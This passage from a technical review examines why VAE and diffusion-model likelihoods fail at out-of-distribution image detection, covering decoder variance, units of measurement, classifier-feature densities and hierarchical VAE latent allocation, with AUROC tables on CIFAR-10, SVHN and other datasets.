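None of the main comparisons shows the effect of changing a Gaussian decoder's variance. The VAEs of Nalisnick and colleagues in 2018, and those of Xiao and colleagues, had no σ² because their decoders gave a separate probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values. Such a decoder can still put nearly all the probability on one value. If it gives black a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly, any other value adds about 12 nats to the negative log-likelihood. A near miss is therefore penalized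 as much as a large error, whereas a Gaussian decoder penalizes larger errors more.

Xiao and colleagues varied the KL weight β from 0.1 to 10, which would be equivalent to varying σ² for a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, but not for theirs. The AUROC on SVHN changed little, staying between 0.15 and 0.19 for the likelihood and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the regret. With a Gaussian decoder, σ² would affect the regret directly. Optimising the code so that the squared error falls by 1 would add 50 nats to the regret at σ² = 0.01 but only 0.5 at σ² = 1, before any change in the KL term.

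*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, U and colleagues, 2021) corrects the likelihood separately for each image, with versions for several types of decoder distribution, and reports that this and a contrast adjustment are enough for robust detection. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) leaves the decoder variance out of its detection score because VAEs typically fix it. The most relevant evidence on a learned variance is still the Fashion-MNIST model of Dai, Wenliang and Wipf, but they detected digits by the reconstruction error rather than the likelihood. Training one VAE at several variances and measuring the AUROC at each would take little compute and would show how much of the reversed ranking comes from the decoder.

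### Is the density wrong, or the test?

The explanations based on pixel variance, background and image complexity overlap heavily, because a simple image usually has a large uniform background and little variance. They describe which images get a high likelihood but do not show whether a perfect model would behave the same way.

The typicality argument implies that even a perfect model could assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, because the exact density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highest near its mean, where almost no samples fall. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argued that the cause is instead estimation error, meaning that the trained models have the wrong density. House numbers hardly ever occur among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 should give them almost no probability. On this view, better models would fix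 the problem. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) adopt this view in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* and look for the error in the architecture.

Another difficulty is that a density depends on the units of measurement. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) illustrates this with a transformation that swaps which of two points has the higher density. The same can happen with images if one stores the square root of each brightness instead. The density is then multiplied by 2√x for each pixel, which is 0.2 at a brightness of 0.01 and 1.8 at 0.81. For 784 pixels, this raises the log density of a uniformly bright image by about 1,720 nats relative to a uniformly dark one, although the two versions describe the same images with the same probabilities. A ratio of two densities for the same image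 avoids this problem because the factor cancels. Dependence on units cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the likelihoods of the VAEs with 256 separate probabilities do not depend on units and those VAEs still failed.

Järve and colleagues also show that a density test assumes unfamiliar images are spread uniformly over the space, which is not true of house numbers. The best possible detector ranks images by the ratio of their density under the unfamiliar source to their density under the familiar one, and ranking by the familiar density alone is equivalent under that assumption. They also cite a theorem that nobody can learn a detector for every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data alone. The intuition is that any useful test has to accept most familiar images, and an unfamiliar source could produce images that fall entirely within the region the test accepts. Daxberger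 and Hernández-Lobato reject likelihood-based scores as unreliable and use disagreement among sampled decoders instead, but the theorem applies to that method as well.

### Likelihood of a classifier's features

If the units matter, one can look for better ones. Järve and colleagues took a classifier that already recognised the familiar classes, ran images through it, and trained a diffusion model on the features in its second-to-last layer. They then used the likelihood of an image's features as the score. The table compares its AUROC with the best of six established methods that used the same classifier:

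| Familiar data | Similar datasets, likelihood | Similar datasets, best other method | Very different datasets, likelihood | Very different datasets, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.837 | 0.638 | 0.939 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood scored 0.933, while pixel likelihoods had scored between 0.08 and 0.19 on the same pair. This is strong evidence that the choice of space matters. But the classifier needed labels, and its features keep what distinguishes the classes and discard much of the background, so the labels explain part of the improvement.

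On ImageNet-200, the method performed close to chance. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features did better, with 0.709 and 0.772, which supports their suspicion and also shows that a more elaborate density model does not always make a better detector.

### Hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent codes, where the lower ones tend to capture texture and the higher ones what the image shows. The usual detection score is a difference of two ELBOs:

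ELBO with all codes from the encoder − ELBO with some layers drawn from the prior

It indicates how much the replaced layers help explain the image. With a shared decoder variance, the logarithmic part cancels here too, but the difference in squared error is still multiplied by 1/(2σ²).

Williamson and colleagues kept the total code length fixed and varied only how they divided it among three layers. For models trained on CIFAR-10, with 228 dimensions in all, the AUROC was:

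| Dimensions per layer, lowest first | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 80, 98 | 0.263 | 0.764 |
| 202, 20, 2 | 0.310 | 0.704 |
| 70, 77, 77 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| 128, 64, 32 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| 170, 43, 11 | 0.880 | 0.965 |

Models of the same kind, trained on the same images, can thus either give house numbers a higher likelihood than familiar images or detect them fairly well as unfamiliar. This supports the view that the problem lies in the trained model. However, the results were unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across runs on SVHN for the division into 70, 77 and 77.

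The best division also differed between training sets. Williamson and colleagues chose it by comparing AUROCs on the same unfamiliar datasets for which they report results, which a user who does not know what unfamiliar images to expect could not do. Training one model also took more than 200 hours. Williamson and colleagues list a Gaussian with a learned variance among the possible decoder distributions but do not compare the distributions, so the effect of the variance remains unknown in these models too.
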